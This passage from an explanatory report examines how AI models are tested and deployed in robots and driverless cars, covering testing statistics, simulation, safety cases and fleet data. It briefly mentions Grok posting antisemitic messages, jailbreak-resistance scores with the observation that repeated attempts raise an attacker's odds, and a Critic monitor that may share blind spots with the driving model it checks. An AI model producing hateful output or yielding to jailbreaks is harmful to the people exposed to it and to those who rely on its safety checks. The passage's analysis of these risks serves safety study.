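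General models can also reduce the engineering work of connecting two companies' products. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), the AI lab Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 connect to a robot dog's sensors and write programs to control it. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the commands. Claude finished four tasks in under ten minutes. A year earlier, the faster of two teams of employees without robotics experience had needed three hours, even with help from an older Claude. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve the model's robotics skills. Claude still could not steer a beach ball back to its starting point.

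Legged robots remain harder to control. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimated that balancing one in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested could make fewer than one every two seconds. None of them could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The study predates Astra, but Galbot's results suggest that the speed gap remains.

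A licensed model can reach a robot's planning layer about as fast as an owned one, and anyone with an account can start using one. The layer that produces movement still needs training data from the particular robot and weeks of work by people who know that robot. A close partnership helps with both, whether or not one partner owns the other.

### Pressure to release

Public promises can speed up a release, but less reliably than executives suggest. In 2019, Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the company began only a small service in June 2025. The hardest part was making the software drive safely, and a public promise could not make that work go faster.

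Promising a release date does more to speed up a product that is nearly ready, and in that case it could do harm. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologised on July 12, blaming a change to the software around the model, and Tesla began installing Grok in new cars the same day. An outside customer might well have postponed the launch, but the executive in charge of both companies had promised the release that week, and Tesla went ahead. The risk to people in the car was small because Grok could only talk.

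Financial incentives add to the pressure. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk with targets that include delivering a million robots and running a million robotaxis. OpenAI may sell shares to the public in early 2027, according to Shao, and a successful demonstration of its humanoid would presumably help the share price.

Independent companies feel this pressure too, because robot makers have investors to impress and labs compete to supply them. But under a licence, both companies have to give in before a bad version reaches the public. On the other hand, an integrated firm takes the whole blame for an accident, which may make it more careful than a lab that can blame its customer. Both arguments are theoretical, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

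### Whether a delay makes people safer

A delay is useful if someone uses the time to look for faults. During the first round of Project Fetch, a runaway robot dog nearly rammed one of the teams, the kind of fault that appears only when people run the machine. Trials might catch such a fault, but price negotiations would not, so common ownership does little harm to safety by removing them, unless the customer would have run its own tests in that time.

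Delay can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves made the best-known case for this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study. They simulated hundreds of possible futures for driverless cars in the United States. In some, regulators allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and in others they waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

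The case for releasing driverless cars sooner depends on knowing whether they are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than people, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year, so a three-month delay would mean about 100 more deaths. But if they were 10% more dangerous, releasing them three months early would cause about 100 additional deaths.

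The argument also depends on the cars replacing human driving, which already kills many people. Most work planned for humanoids, such as sorting brackets or folding laundry, kills hardly anyone, so robots that do it can prevent few deaths and could easily cause some. The argument would be stronger for robots that took over roofing or mining, provided they removed people from danger rather than simply working beside them.

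Researchers can compare driving safety by deaths and injuries per mile. Humanoids have no equivalent measure, because their tasks vary so much and few of them work among the public. A maker could not currently show that its humanoid was 10% safer than a person, even if it were true.

The RAND result also depends on the machines improving after release and on the public tolerating early accidents. Humanoids may well improve with use, but public tolerance is harder to predict, since a robot that injured a child at home could set back the whole industry, including the makers of safer robots. Finally, the study counted ordinary crashes, which mostly happen one at a time, whereas a faulty update that reached thousands of robots overnight could cause many accidents at once.

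Getting new models into driverless cars sooner probably saves lives if the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. For humanoid robots, a delay of a few months mostly costs money. A company can also send out repairs at once and hold back new abilities until it has tested them.

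## How much can be tested before release?

Testing before release can find a machine's common faults, but it can rarely show how often the machine will kill or badly injure someone. That would take years of operation, and a model update partway through would cast doubt on the earlier results. To compensate, companies use simulation, closed courses, gradual release and written safety arguments. A lab and a maker with the same owner can do some of this better together, but a separate maker buying the lab's model can run its own tests and reject the model.

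### Why rare accidents need so much testing

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of causing a death in every mile it drives. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is almost exactly e^(−rn). A company that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r must drive so far that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

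Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study. They put the American traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the test needs about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. At that distance, a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of causing one death or none, from solving e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05. A second death would add roughly another 140 million miles.

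Many good cars would also fail this test. A car twice as safe as a human driver would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a system that avoids minor crashes could still fail badly at high speed. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. That was still short of the 275 million needed to test the death rate, and Waymo had changed its software many times during those miles.

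For robots, hours are a more sensible measure of testing than miles. Humanoids have no agreed safety target, so this example uses one serious injury per million hours. Showing that a robot does better than this takes 3 million hours without a serious injury, or 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day for 150 days. A start-up with 50 robots working the same hours would need more than eight years.

One serious injury per million hours is not a strict target, either. If the million robots in Musk's pay plan all worked 20 hours a day, they would run for 7.3 billion hours a year and, at that rate, seriously injure 7,300 people. The 1,000 test robots would need 41 years to show a rate a hundred times lower.

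All of this holds only if the test resembles the later use. Three million hours of sorting parts behind a fence provide very little evidence of how safe a robot would be in a kitchen with a toddler.

### How much evidence survives an update

The formula also assumes that the machine doesn't change during the test. If a company had started the 150-day robot test the day Gemini Robotics 2 came out, it would still have had about 940,000 hours of testing left to run when version 2.5 came out 103 days later.

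New versions can behave very differently from earlier ones. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported that success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93% with version 2.5, and success at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. A robot that never managed to close the lid and now nearly always does must be moving in new ways, which its earlier safety record doesn't cover.

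Even the success rates are hard to compare across releases. In the November figures, the success rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%, yet Google had reported 32% for a dustpan task in July. Either the earlier model in the November comparison was not the one tested in July, or the task had changed.

Some evidence carries over to a new version of the model. Tests of an emergency stop with its own circuit still apply, and so do endurance tests on a gearbox, unless the new model works the joints harder. For the model's behaviour, a company could count old test hours at a discount. If the target were 3 million hours and the company counted 3 million old hours at half their value, it would need another 1.5 million. Someone has to set the discount by judging how similar the two versions are, because no formula can. The company can also replay situations in which earlier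 versions failed, but this only catches old faults that have come back.

The surest way to preserve test evidence is to put the functions that prevent injury outside the model. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, an essay by an engineer with forty years in industrial control systems, argues that success rates are the wrong measure. Nuclear and aerospace engineers approve a system based on how it behaves when it fails. In the essay's example, a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand is fit to ship, but one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreversible is not.

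That works well for an arm bolted to the floor, which can just stop. But a humanoid that loses power to its motors may fall on somebody, so its safety depends partly on the software that keeps it upright. The company has to retest that software whenever it changes.

### Simulation

Waymo's driving software has covered billions of simulated miles. Simulation is cheap and hurts nobody, and engineers can repeat a dangerous moment as often as they like. But it is hard to know whether the simulated world behaves enough like the real one.

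A world model is an AI model that generates simulated surroundings which respond to a machine's actions. Waymo built its world model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own driving recordings, so they contain little information about events its cars have never encountered. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo can use it to simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained the model further to produce readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, as well as camera images.

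In the simulation, engineers can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going at a junction where it gave way. They can also move other road users, change the traffic lights, or ask in plain words for snow or darkness. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

A count of simulated crashes is not a crash rate, since engineers choose how often the elephant appears. To get a real rate, they have to multiply the frequency of each situation on real roads by the chance that the car handles it badly, and then add up the results:

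r = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Simulation can estimate the p's, but the f's have to be measured on real roads. Suppose a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, and the simulated car kills someone in one of every 50 runs. That situation alone contributes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If it actually occurs five times as often, it contributes 1.0, nearly the death rate for human drivers. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

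Errors in the p's are harder to find. Waymo's announcement gave no figures comparing the simulator with real driving. Engineers can check simulations of common events against recorded drives, but for a tornado they have almost nothing to compare with, and a realistic picture of snow does not guarantee a realistic braking distance. Waymo also uses Google's models both to train its driving software and to simulate the road. If the software and the simulator share an error about how floodwater behaves, the car could pass a test it ought to fail. This risk is theoretical, and nobody has shown that it has happened at Waymo.

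Robotics has better data on the gap between simulated and real performance. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's results for its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner succeeded 60.0% of the time when it directed a real robot and 42.9% when it directed a simulated one. For the previous version, 1.6, the figures were 48.6% and 37.4%. The simulation correctly showed that the new planner was better, but it showed only about half the improvement and underestimated both versions' success rates. A simulator that underestimates success is safer than one that overestimates it, but a company needs real trials to tell which kind it has.

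Google DeepMind has also compared a simulator based on generated video with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of its robot model and five tasks on a two-armed robot. The simulator was good at predicting which versions would do better. That is useful for choosing a version to release, but it doesn't tell the company how often the robot would injure people.

### Closed courses and staged release

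On a closed course, engineers use real hardware to stage dangerous situations, such as a child-sized dummy stepping out between parked cars. By the same formula, they need 300 runs without a hit to show with 95% confidence that the car hits the dummy less than once in 100 attempts. Testing twenty such situations would take 6,000 runs, and engineers might have to start again with a new model. They can also stage only the dangers they have thought of.

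In a staged release, a company sends a new version to a few machines, watches them, and then sends it to the rest. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots and gives the new version to 100 of them for a week. If each runs 20 hours a day, together they run for 14,000 hours. A fault that injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average has about a 75% chance of showing up in that time, while one that injures someone once every million hours has a 1.4% chance.

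Staging therefore protects well against gross faults but poorly against rare ones. A company can learn more from the same week by recording near misses, which are more common than injuries. People who work or live beside the first 100 robots bear the risk, perhaps without knowing that the software is new.

### Google DeepMind's safety benchmarks

Google DeepMind has published a series of benchmarks named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. They mostly test whether a model can recognize danger, and developers can run them without moving a robot.

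The first, ASIMOV (2025), tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is acceptable in a given scene. For one part, researchers took real images from an existing robotics dataset and edited them to contain something undesirable. They then generated both acceptable and unacceptable instructions, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Some prompts include a "constitution", a written set of rules for the robot. Google DeepMind reported that the best combination of model and rules agreed with people's judgments 84.3% of the time. The validation set for the edited images has only 50 examples, so even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

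*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether a model can notice a risk, reason about it and decide when to step in. It uses realistic images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, made with generative models from accounts of real injuries and the operating limits of robots. In a similar example from Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics 1.5 identified the danger of a shock in a video of a child near an electrical outlet and put the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

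Google DeepMind also tests how well its planning models obey physical limits and detect people nearby. Utomo gives the scores, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol for comparison:

| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within a metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

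Version 1.6, which Google released in April 2026 specifically for robots, did worse on both tests than two general-purpose models. Version 2 fixed most of that within four months. It still erred on 7% of the proximity test, and that figure does not distinguish stopping needlessly from failing to stop.

ASIMOV-Agentic, released with version 2, tests how well the planner supervises the movement model. Parada says the planner should refuse unsafe calls to that model, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when unsure. Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic score and refer readers to a separate safety report.

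The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether a model recognizes dangerous requests that look routine. It has hundreds of prompts covering dozens of types of situations, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it used to help develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, and 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网科技 treats these as ASIMOV-Jailbreak scores, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. Either way, the 99.5% is for Argon, not the model that moves the robot's arms. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%.

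Researchers outside Google have found much worse results, though with older models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeAgentBench, on which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of plainly hazardous tasks. Another benchmark in the survey, AgentSafe, has 1,350 hazardous tasks and scores perception, planning and execution separately. Separate scores are useful for robots because the movement model may spill a hot cup even if the planner correctly identifies it as hot.

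### What the Mercedes-Benz trial showed

In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, Apptronik's Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets with 96% success. The trial is some of the best public evidence of how a licensed model performs on a real production line. At the plants in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

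Google did not disclose how long the task took, as 凤凰网科技 pointed out, or how often a person had to step in. It also left out the number of trials, which greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the plausible range would be about 95% to 97%.

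Human intervention during a test can also inflate a robot's results. If a technician straightened a tangled bracket before the robot tried again, the robot might get credit for a success that was partly the technician's.

Even a complete account of the 96% would provide little information about injuries. The published figure does not show whether the other 4% involved nuisances, such as a bracket in the wrong container, or emergencies, such as an arm swinging into a worker. If the robots had run for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone, the formula would show only that they injure people fewer than three times per 1,000 hours. That upper limit is 3,000 times the example target.

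### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it combines several kinds of incomplete evidence. For the bracket-sorting robot, the main claim might be that it can work in one part of one plant without an unacceptable risk of serious injury. That claim would depend on narrower claims that the arms cannot exceed a certain force, that the robot stops before anyone comes within reach, and that a fall would not hit a walkway. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as a force measurement for the first and a thousand trial stops for the second.

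The new United Nations rules for automated driving take a similar approach by requiring manufacturers to show that their systems are safe. A safety case also helps with updates. If engineers have recorded which claims depend on the model, they know which ones a new version puts in doubt.

The argument can be much weaker than it looks when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Suppose a planner misses 7% of the people who approach, and a separate laser scanner misses one in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both safeguards miss only seven people in a million. But if the second safeguard is another program using the same camera, a dirty lens can make both miss the same person, and multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates the risk.

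Companies can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left many hazards unresolved without making clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. A third organisation, QinetiQ, was supposed to provide independent advice but signed off anyway. Although the three organisations were separate, none of them had checked the aircraft's safety carefully enough.

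### Who can test what

Waymo's simulator is an example of what common ownership can add to testing. Google DeepMind's researchers helped with it, and Waymo fitted it to the sensors on its own cars. An integrated firm can also start testing on its machines while the lab is still training the model, and ask the lab to fix faults in the model itself. Google could license Genie 3 to an unrelated carmaker, but the carmaker would have to give Google details of its sensors and probably recordings of its driving.

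Waymo said the collaboration would also help it expand to more markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). If Waymo uses all of the gain from better simulation to launch sooner, its service in each new city won't be any safer.

A lab that licenses its model widely cannot test it on every robot and task. Google DeepMind warns potential testers on its safety page that it hasn't tried its models on "every make or model of robot". Results from one robot often do not hold for another. gmagazine reported that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, after training on examples from each robot, succeeded 75.6% of the time on a Dexmate robot and 53.3% on a smaller one called the SO101. Testing each of ten tasks 300 times on each of 20 kinds of robot would take 60,000 runs for every new version of a model.

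A lab's customers can do some of the testing. A robot maker knows its own hardware and the places where people will use it, and it can refuse a version that fails its tests. It usually knows much less about the model, including what the lab trained it on and how two versions differ. It may also have too little time to test a new version. When Google retired version 1.6 of its planning model, customers had 32 days to switch to version 2, too few to repeat a 150-day test. The two versions' scores suggest that the switch probably made robots safer, but customers had to rely mainly on what Google told them.

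Two separate rounds of testing can be very effective. If the lab catches 80% of dangerous faults and the customer catches 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. An integrated firm would have to catch 96% to match them. These percentages are invented and probably overstate the benefit of licensing, because the faults the lab misses will tend to be the ones that are hard to catch. A customer that only reads the lab's report adds almost nothing. An integrated firm can create some independence by giving a separate team the power to refuse a release, although both teams still report to the same chief executive.

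Mercedes-Benz was well placed to provide a strong independent check in its trial, because it had its own workers and production to protect and no ownership tie to the lab. But it has not published its own test results, and the 96% figure came from Google, which supplied the model.

The number of robots may matter more than who owns them. A maker with 100 robots would need over four years to reach 3 million hours. Twelve such makers running the same version of the model could reach that total in 125 days if they pooled their records. But the combined hours would be evidence only about what the robots have in common, chiefly the model. Each maker would also have to let its competitors see when its robots hurt people.

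## What does data from machines in use do for safety?

Machines in use run into situations that no tester staged, and a company that records them can train its next model to handle them better. This works best on common faults, and each improvement takes more operating hours than the last. In a standard model of reliability, halving the failure rate can take ten times as many hours. An integrated firm can learn from everything its own fleet records. A lab that supplies many makers could learn from far more machines, but only if its contracts give it access to the recordings.

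### From a near miss to an update

A fleet records far more video than anyone could study, so engineers write programs called triggers to pick out the moments worth keeping. One such moment might be when a driverless taxi brakes late for a cyclist who comes out from behind a van, even if the cyclist is unharmed. A simple trigger reacts to hard braking. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said his team had written 221 triggers while teaching the cars to manage without radar. One reacted when the radar and the cameras disagreed, and another when the car entered or left a tunnel.

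Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to search its recordings for bad driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. It also uses feedback from riders and local communities, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

The company then uploads the recording and labels it, marking the cyclist, the van and the moment the cyclist came into view. Software does most of the labeling and can use the later part of the recording, which shows what happened next, but it still makes mistakes. Google's planning model for robots finds the right moment in a video 91.3% of the time, Hansen and Xu report. At that rate, it would mark the wrong moment in about 870 of every 10,000 recordings.

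Retraining needs an example of what the car should have done. In a supervised car, the driver may have supplied one by braking. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so Waymo generates a better response and trains on that, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Engineers then test the new version in simulation on the near miss and on older failures, to check that it fixes the new problem without bringing back old ones. If the new version passes the company's safety review, it goes out to the fleet.

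If no trigger catches an event, it never enters this loop. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the Critic from the same underlying model as the driving software, so both could have the same blind spot, such as failing to recognize a child in a bulky costume as a person. A separate program in the car provides some protection by checking every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and a parent frightened by how the car drove near their child can also complain.

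### Running a new version silently

A company can also install a new version on machines in use without letting it control them. The live version keeps driving while the new one receives the same camera images and computes what it would do. The car's computer records the cases where the two differ by more than a set amount. Tesla calls this shadow mode, and Karpathy's team went through seven rounds of it for the radar project.

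Silent running tests the new version on real roads at almost no risk. If the two versions differed in some important way once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 30 million miles a day would record 3,000 disagreements daily. Someone still has to work out which version was right each time, and the fleet records no disagreement when both versions would have missed a cyclist.

The more basic limit is that the new version's decisions never affect what happens next. If it had been in control and braked a second earlier, the car would have been somewhere else a second later, and the cyclist might have reacted differently. But the live version keeps control, and the new one always starts from wherever that version has taken the car. Small errors that would have built up over half a minute therefore never do. Waymo makes the same criticism of simulations that only replay recordings, in which the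 surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Engineers can get around this by taking the situations where the two versions disagree and running them in a simulator with road users that respond.

Silent running probably works less well for robot arms. If the version in control reaches for a mug from the left and the silent version would have reached from the right, both safely, the camera images stop matching the silent version's plan within a fraction of a second. Silent running should work better for decisions such as whether to stop when a person walks in.

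### How quickly failures fall

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of several kinds of machinery under development, including a jet engine. Again and again, he found much the same pattern, which later engineers wrote as

N(t) = a·t^b

Here N is the total number of failures so far and t is the total operating time of all the machines. The constant a sets the scale, and b measures how fast failures keep coming. If b is 1, nothing is improving. If b is below 1, each new hour brings fewer failures than the one before. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

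r(t) = a·b·t^(b−1)

With b = 0.7, ten times the hours multiplies the rate by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. A robot fleet that had 100 failures in its first 10,000 hours would develop like this:

| Total hours | Total failures | Current failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | One per 143 hours |
| 100,000 | 501 | One per 285 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,512 | One per 569 hours |

Cutting the rate to a tenth would take more than 2,000 times the hours. The curve has no point at which a machine becomes safe, so round-number targets are hard to justify. Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of real driving for safe unsupervised operation, and Tesla's supervised cars passed that total in May 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). If Tesla's failures followed the curve with b = 0.7, the next 5 billion miles would lower the rate by only 11%.

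The model assumes that the machines keep doing the same kind of work and that the company keeps counting failures the same way. It also assumes that engineers keep finding and removing causes of failure while adding few new ones. So b describes how well a company repairs its product, and a company that collected recordings but never acted on them would have a b of 1. The model counts a dropped bracket the same as a person's broken arm, so total failures could fall while the number of injuries stays the same.

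A large update can make this model of failure rates inaccurate, because the earlier failures came from a machine that has since partly changed. If a new AI model returned the fleet in the table from its failure rate at 100,000 hours to its rate at 10,000, the rate would double, and the fleet would need another 90,000 hours to recover. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take four and a half days. Fifty robots would take 90 days, and Google's last two robot models came out 103 days apart. A small maker that installed every new version could spend most of its time getting back to its earlier failure rate, and might do better to skip some versions.

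### What the fleets record

Tesla collects most of its driving data from customers, who supervise the software in their own cars. 新浪财经's *FSD累计行驶超150亿英里，技术壁垒到底有多高？* (2026) puts the total at 15 billion miles by the end of September, with 1.74 million subscribers. The article is labelled as AI-written, but its mileage figure is plausible. Tesla's cars were adding about 29 million miles a day in late April, and reaching 15 billion by the end of September would have taken about 34 million a day.

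Tesla's driverless taxis have covered much less distance than Waymo's, which had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June (Waymo, 2026). Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July and more than a million in early September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that the company did not make clear whether that included supervised rides. The fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker.

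Waymo's engineers argue that driverless miles are more useful than supervised ones. A human supervisor may slow down early out of habit, so the company never learns what its software would have done. Waymo calls the step from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interpreted as criticism of Tesla. Waymo competes with Tesla, which gives it a reason to favor driverless data. Supervised driving has an advantage too, because a driver who takes over marks the event and demonstrates a better response, although the takeover can't show whether the car would have crashed.

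The size of Tesla's fleet helps in collecting data on rare events. The table shows how long it would take, on average, for one to occur in fleets of different sizes. The robot fleets are invented examples.

| Fleet | Use per day | How often the event happens | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, supervised | About 34 million miles | Once in 100 million miles | 3 days |
| Waymo, driverless | About half a million miles | Once in 100 million miles | 200 days |
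| 1,000 robots | 20,000 hours | Once in a million hours | 50 days |
| 50 robots | 1,000 hours | Once in a million hours | Nearly 3 years |

Robot makers publish much less about their fleets. Humanoid.guide noted that Google gave no deployment counts when it released Gemini Robotics 2. Figure, which has been more open than most, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. By comparison, Waymo's cars have run for nearly 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

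With so few robots at work, OpenAI is setting out to produce its own data. Its job advertisements describe a large, permanently running site full of robot workstations, according to 虎嗅网. A manager would track the operators' productivity and the machines' downtime, much as in a factory. Workers there take the risk instead of the public, and they know they are working with experimental robots. But a workstation has no toddlers or pets, so the recordings will contain few of the surprises that make homes dangerous.

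### When a few examples are enough

Google DeepMind's recent work suggests that a robot can learn new skills without a large fleet. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) tested its first on-device robot model on seven delicate tasks, such as zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing. Given fewer than 100 examples, the model succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the lab's larger model. Google DeepMind trained the on-device model on one type of robot, then adapted it to two others, including Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) released a model whose training on one type of robot helps it control another. The on-device model that needs fewer than 200 examples for an unfamiliar robot builds on the same technique, according to Parada.

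Gemini 4 Argon can also extract more information from each attempt, including failed ones. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes "hindsight labeling", in which the model reviews a recording and estimates how far the task had progressed at each moment. A sudden drop in that estimate shows roughly where the robot went wrong. Argon can also turn a robot's camera images into a simulation. In one demonstration, it built a virtual copy of a pedal bin and used it to practise the movements of a Boston Dynamics Spot before the real robot stepped on the pedal and dropped in a can.

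These methods make a fleet less valuable for teaching robots skills, but they do much less to replace it as a way of finding dangers. Two hundred examples can show a robot how to do a job but include few of the things that might go wrong. Even 200 real attempts without an injury would show only that the robot injures someone in fewer than about 1.5% of attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) tracked collision rates on particular robots, but mainly while they stood still and used two arms, and its evaluation leaves out the risks of robots that move around. A maker could adapt the model to a new machine in an afternoon and have almost no evidence about the machine's safety.

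Waymo goes further and says that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace its driverless miles. Waymo benefits from this claim because it has more of those miles than any American rival, but the number of miles needed to observe rare events also supports it.

### Who may learn from whose machines

An integrated firm can, in principle, combine a recording of an accident with the repair log, the customer's complaint and the training history of the model that caused it, but the companies in a group may keep much of this data separate. Waymo has described how Google's models help it, but its posts do not mention Google DeepMind training Gemini on the taxis' recordings. Similarly, xAI does not automatically get to train on data from Tesla's 15 billion miles of driving.

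A lab that only supplies a model may learn very little from the robots that use it. 虎嗅网 argues that this is one reason OpenAI wants its own robots. If OpenAI remained a supplier, the robot makers and their customers would keep the most valuable recordings, those of failed attempts and of hands touching objects. The robot's design also limits what anyone can learn, since a hand without touch sensors doesn't record how hard it squeezed.

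Yet a supplier could also learn the most. If twelve makers of equal size used one model and the lab learned from all their failures, it would have twelve times the hours of any one maker. With b = 0.7, the rate of failures caused by the shared model would fall to 47% of what each maker could achieve alone. Some failures come from a particular gripper or battery instead, so if only half came from the shared model, pooling would cut the total by about a quarter.

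Google gives up most of this benefit with its standard promise not to train on paying customers' data. The promise protects customers' secrets and the privacy of people on camera, but it also means that one maker's discovery of a fault may not help the other eleven. A contract could allow a compromise in which makers send the lab a description or simulated copy of each failure and keep the video. The lab would then have to warn its other customers without revealing whose robot had failed.

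Aviation shows that competitors can share such information. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. American airlines also pool flight data through a programme that the non-profit organisation MITRE helps to run. Neither NASA nor MITRE competes with the airlines. A lab that is building its own humanoid, as OpenAI is, would have a harder time persuading a dozen robot makers to share their failures with it. An integrated firm has the same problem with its rivals, so it will usually learn only from its own machines.

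### The costs of learning in public

People who share a street with a machine bear some of the risk while its maker learns. A cyclist beside a Tesla is exposed to experimental software without having chosen it, unlike the subscriber supervising it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button and "you have to deal with the consequences" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Total failures can also rise even as the machines improve. If a company makes its fleet ten times larger while halving the failure rate per machine, it will have five times as many failures per day.

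The usual defense of letting driverless cars learn on public roads is that human drivers learn there too, and far more dangerously. If a driverless car is already safer than the driver it replaces, the people around it are safer even while the company is still learning. This argument is strong for Waymo, if its reported safety record holds up, but weak for humanoids, which would mostly take over work that is already safe.

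A large fleet does not guarantee that a company will fix every serious fault it encounters. In August 2026 a driver reported that a Tesla running the latest software failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is one driver's account, but railway crossings are common, and Tesla's cars had by then covered well over 10 billion supervised miles. Simulation is the best way to prepare for rare events, but engineers have to notice such an event before they can simulate it.

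Software fixes can cause new problems. Zuoning Yin and colleagues studied several large operating systems and found in 2011 that between 15% and 24% of the fixes they sampled for released software were faulty. The problem may be worse with neural networks, because retraining to improve one behaviour can unintentionally change others. In October 2021 Tesla delayed a driving update after its testers found that it handled some left turns worse than before. After the release, some cars began braking for collisions that were not about to happen. The connection that delivered the faulty update also let Tesla start undoing the change within a day, and Tesla later recalled 11,704 cars.

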